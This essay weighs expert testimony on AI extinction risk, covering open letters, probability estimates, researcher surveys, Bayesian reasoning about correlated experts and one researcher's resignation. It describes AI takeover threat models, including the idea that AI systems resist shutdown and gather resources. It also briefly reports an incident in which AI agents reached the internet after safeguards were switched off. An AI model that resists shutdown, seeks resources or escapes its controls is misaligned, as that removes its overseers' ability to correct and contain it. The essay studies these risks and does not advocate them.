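The third is a letter from employees of the AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version has 1,171 signatures, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a slightly higher total the day after the letter's release in July. The signers believe there is a real risk that automated AI research will make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They didn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

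The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so the letter had support from management as well as staff. The signers' personal comments show how much people who sign the same letter can disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI really will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it.

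### From 10 percent to 95

Many of these scientists have also given numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected estimates of the chance that AI will lead to catastrophe:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | 20% |
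| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | under 0.01% |

These people weren't all answering the same question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome that people could survive. Christiano's 46 percent covers every way humanity might irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

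Some people with credentials share Yudkowsky's pessimism, including Yampolskiy and Hendrycks, who both have doctorates in computer science. But a novice who defers to Hinton or Bengio should conclude that humanity will probably survive. Raising the probability of extinction from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 95 percent (19 to 1) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171, and Hinton agreeing that the danger exists is not evidence that strong. If anything, his estimate is evidence against Yudkowsky's, since Hinton knows the arguments for doom and finds them much less convincing.

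Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 percent already takes other people's opinions into account. He said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that he gave a lower figure because others thought the risk was smaller. Lewis recommended this practice, but a novice who averages Hinton's estimate with those of less worried experts will count those experts' views twice.

People who devote their careers to the subject don't usually share Yudkowsky's near certainty either. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

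### What surveys of researchers found

Famous signers are a small and unusual group, so surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that policy view without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

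Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers open questions about their worries. Only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, and the common answers were misinformation, job loss and surveillance. Intelligibberish argues that surveys asking for a probability of extinction lead people toward extreme outcomes, because anyone asked for a number will give one. That may be true, but an open question mostly measures what comes to mind first. For example, homeowners asked about their worries will probably mention the mortgage before a fire, even though most buy fire insurance.

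Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. This idea is a basic step in Yudkowsky's argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

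Understanding the argument may make people worried, or only people who are already worried may bother to learn the vocabulary. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and an expert may know the idea without knowing its name. But a novice can reasonably ask whether an expert who dismisses the danger has ever encountered the argument, since someone who hasn't can't have found the flaw in it.

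The largest survey is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction question, and they had asked two of the versions the year before:

| Year | Answers | Response rate | What researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,321 | 15% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
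| 2023 | 655 | 15% | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 661 | 15% | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |
| 2022 | 149 | 17% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | 162 | 17% | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so answers to the third version should have been lower than answers to the first. The median was twice as high in both years, presumably because mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. In a survey like this, the difference between an answer of 5 percent and one of 10 percent may come entirely from the wording.

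Individual answers varied much more than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for the first version, which is far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. That minority can't have included many people as sure as Yudkowsky. Even if everyone else had answered zero, at most 17 percent of respondents could have said 95 percent or more (16.2 ÷ 95), and the real share must have been lower because the others didn't all answer zero. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

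Critics worry that people who fear AI were more likely to reply. If 38 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, the share among everyone invited could range from about 6 percent, if no one who didn't reply would have said the same, to 91 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, and the organizers reduced the problem by revealing little about the survey's content before people agreed to take part. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, defends the methods of the whole series, which began in 2016. AI Impacts was for years a project based at MIRI, so its defense is not disinterested.

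Self-selection can distort results like these. Organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question before the event, and the average answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average.

### LeCun, Marcus and Kaplan

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is the clearest sign that credentials can't settle the matter. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the same work on neural networks, yet LeCun puts the chance below one in 10,000, at least 1,000 times lower than their estimates. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will gradually make AI safe by building goals and limits into it, much as they made jet engines safe. He may be right, but to give an estimate that low he has to be extremely sure how machines that don't exist yet will behave, and Yudkowsky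 has to be similarly sure to give such a high one.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks AI is dangerous, but not in the way Yudkowsky thinks it is. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks letting companies police themselves isn't enough. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that superintelligent machines will probably exist one day. But he says even a superintelligence with a motive to kill every human would need a way to do it, and he has never seen people who predict extinction address this well. He found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* weak and unconvincing in the part that describes the killing.

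This is a good objection, because killing most people is much easier than killing everyone, and people who know nothing about AI can ask how it would get from one to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can predict a much stronger chess player's moves, only that the player will win. But that comparison assumes a game the stronger side can always win, and Marcus is questioning whether extinction is like that.

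Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. His long career makes him worth listening to. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed him about the fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and rise up, which he called "complete and absolute nonsense". He may well be right, but in this passage he isn't addressing Yudkowsky's argument, which is that extinction would be a side effect, not the result of a revolt by resentful machines.

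### When a second believer adds weight

Supporters of each side like to count the experts who agree with them. In Goldman's example, followers who slavishly repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence for it. Most real experts, however, are partly independent of one another, and it is possible to work out how much evidence their agreement provides.

Suppose a novice gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being right. Ann, a competent expert, would believe it 80 percent of the time if it were right and 20 percent of the time if it were wrong. She does believe it, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 31 percent. Then the novice learns that Bob, who is equally competent, believes it too. Suppose Bob adopts Ann's view half the time and otherwise judges for himself. Given that Ann believes it, the chance that Bob does is

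if the warning is right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if the warning is wrong: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

His agreement therefore has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5:

| How Bob forms his view | Ratio for his agreement | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies Ann | 1 | 31% |
| Copies Ann half the time | 1.5 | 40% |
| Always judges for himself | 4 | 64% |

If Bob disagrees with Ann, he must have judged for himself. The chance that he disagrees is 0.1 if the warning is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. That ratio of 0.25 cancels the evidence from Ann's belief, and it would be the same if Bob never copied anyone. So agreement within a close group is weak evidence, but a member's disagreement with the group deserves as much weight as the judgment of an equally competent outsider.

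Many of the people who warn about AI learned the arguments from one another. Christiano has debated Yudkowsky for years. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, used to work at MIRI. Hinton is more independent, because he started warning about AI only in 2023, after decades of building neural networks. One of his main reasons is that copies of a digital model can instantly share what each has learned, an idea that came from his own field.

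Their estimates also cluster suspiciously around 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. Hubinger gives more than 10 percent, and Hinton gives 10 to 20. Each of them may have worked out the figure, or 10 percent may be the number that worried people in the field have learned to give.

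Language models are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Their median was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models learned from much of the same text, including what people had written about this question, so their 241 answers are worth little more than a single opinion.

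Skeptics copy one another too. People who work at the same AI company, or who have all invested in such companies, may be calm because they share an outlook. The same may be true of academics who have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) cites several of these academics, including Jack Stilgoe, Kate Devlin and Melanie Mitchell, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. They know a lot, but a novice shouldn't count each one's view as independent evidence that the danger is exaggerated. By the arithmetic above, a worried researcher from that circle or a relaxed one from MIRI would be more informative.

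### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 a warning from inside the companies reached more people than any of the public statements. Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced on X that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

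The researcher who quit Anthropic made a more careful argument than the headlines did. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He said that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

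Critics first attacked Coxon's seniority. Some called him an entry-level employee, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called him a junior researcher. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but called "entry-level" absurd for someone who had already spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon was not a leader of either company, but he didn't need to be one to hear what his colleagues thought.

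Other critics attacked his motives. Marcus mentions a thread that portrayed Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. But Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm representing prominent AI safety figures was booking his interviews. Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) repeated the charge on a conservative website.

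If the report is accurate, Coxon misled people about his publicity, and they should trust his unsupported word somewhat less. But others soon supported his most important factual claim. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied under his own name that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Even if a publicist booked Coxon's interviews, that wouldn't explain why a serving manager at Anthropic agreed with him. Two days after Coxon's post, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

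Hubinger corroborated a claim about beliefs. Marcus pointed out that Coxon was in a position to speak to some things while others were outside his expertise, and that the media rarely separate them. After three years inside, Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies commonly thought, and Marcus accepts that at least some of them are sincere. But that experience doesn't establish whether AI could kill everybody by 2030, and Marcus sees little reason to think that employees of AI companies have broad expertise in how the world works. The same limit applies to employees who say that everything will be fine.

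Ball noticed something similar in Coxon's television interviews. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he brought up the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer. That incident was already public, and Ball says he could have made up the same story without any inside knowledge. This weakens Coxon's authority on extinction but makes his case easier to examine, because anyone can look at his evidence.

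### Work that nobody outside can inspect

Coxon's critics could look up where he had worked, but they couldn't examine his work because AI companies treat their pretraining methods as trade secrets. A researcher may spend three years improving a famous model without publishing anything, so a short publication list is poor evidence of that researcher's ability. Suppose that 80 percent of excellent pretraining researchers at these companies and 85 percent of mediocre ones publish nothing during those years. The likelihood ratio for an empty record is then 80 ÷ 85, or about 0.94, which barely lowers the odds that a researcher is excellent.

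A novice has to rely on cruder signs instead. These companies turn away most applicants, so being hired by two of them for technical work is a credential of a kind, though it shows skill at building AI, not at predicting its effects. Colleagues can also vouch for someone, as Hubinger vouched for Coxon's account. But if an insider says that unpublished results are frightening, outsiders cannot tell whether the results are solid or the insider has misread them, so a novice should give the claim less weight than a result that other researchers could check.

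Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this excuse for most of their careers. Apart from MIRI's few years of secret research, their reputation is based on published work.

### Shares, books, donations and reputations

Nearly everyone in this dispute gains something from being believed. AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, and Fortune reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell stock to the public when Coxon resigned. Skeptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is meant to make a product seem all-powerful. Crilly (2026) reports in *Security expert* the charge that Anthropic, which wants customers to see it as the responsible company, is engaging in hype when it warns about its own models. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) says that Anthropic's allies back several organizations that issue warnings.

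Donors fund people who warn about AI, and Marcus estimates the total may be close to a billion dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestseller, but Marcus and Kaplan also sell books about AI. Jensen Huang sells chips that a ban would make worthless to many of his customers. LeCun has started his own AI company and has spent years telling the public not to worry, so changing his mind would be embarrassing, as it would be for Yudkowsky. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) writes that he watched Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders make their cases one after another on the BBC and found none of them credible.

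Both sides have interests, so pointing them out doesn't favor either. A more useful test is whether someone would have made the same statement even if it were false. Huang would have a reason to say that AI is safe whether or not it is, so his reassurance is almost no evidence either way. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is more informative, because a company about to sell shares would presumably want investors to hear that it has one. Candor about risk is part of Anthropic's image, however, which weakens the example. An interest in alarm also can't explain everything that people who warn about AI want, since a worldwide ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose would wreck Anthropic's business.

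Coxon and Hinton both gave up jobs before speaking freely, Hinton at Google in 2023. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and a resignation is weak evidence of the size of a risk. When Marcus declined to sign the extinction statement in 2023, he asked why anyone who believed in the danger would keep building AI. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes him calling it a fair question. By Coxon's account, they continue because everyone expects somebody less careful to take their place. This makes the builders' behavior consistent with real fear, though well-paid people also have an interest in believing it.

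### Does working in the industry make people less reliable?

Ball thinks that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on its future, the opposite of what the media assume. In his view, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and its employees have come to believe it. He thinks Hubinger's 10 percent figure has no basis. He adds that Hinton's claims about consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind dismays drug developers by forecasting an end to all disease within about a decade.

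People who expect AI to transform everything are more likely to take a job building it, so the prevalence of this belief among laboratory staff is partly a result of who applied. Suppose that 70 percent of such employees would warn of extinction if the danger were real, and 50 percent would do so if it weren't. One warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.4, much less than the public probably assumes.

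But that is still above 1. Selection and self-importance are reasons to discount what employees say, but they don't justify preferring the opinion of someone who has never trained a model. Ball also says that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, though specialists recently predicted AI's capabilities better than skilled outside forecasters did. Most of the specialists' wrong predictions have been about other fields, such as radiology, and extinction involves many fields outside their own.

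Ball himself relies on technical expertise to explain the OpenAI break-in. He cites Mitchell, a computer scientist, who says engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Mitchell also says the engineers could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention. A novice needs help from someone who understands these systems to judge whether Mitchell is right, and some of the people who know most about them work at the companies.

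His best suggestion is that interviewers ask people like Hubinger how they arrived at their numbers, which they rarely do. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked what the estimate was based on, which steps were outside his expertise and what would make him lower it. Interviewers should ask LeCun the same questions about his estimate of one in 10,000.
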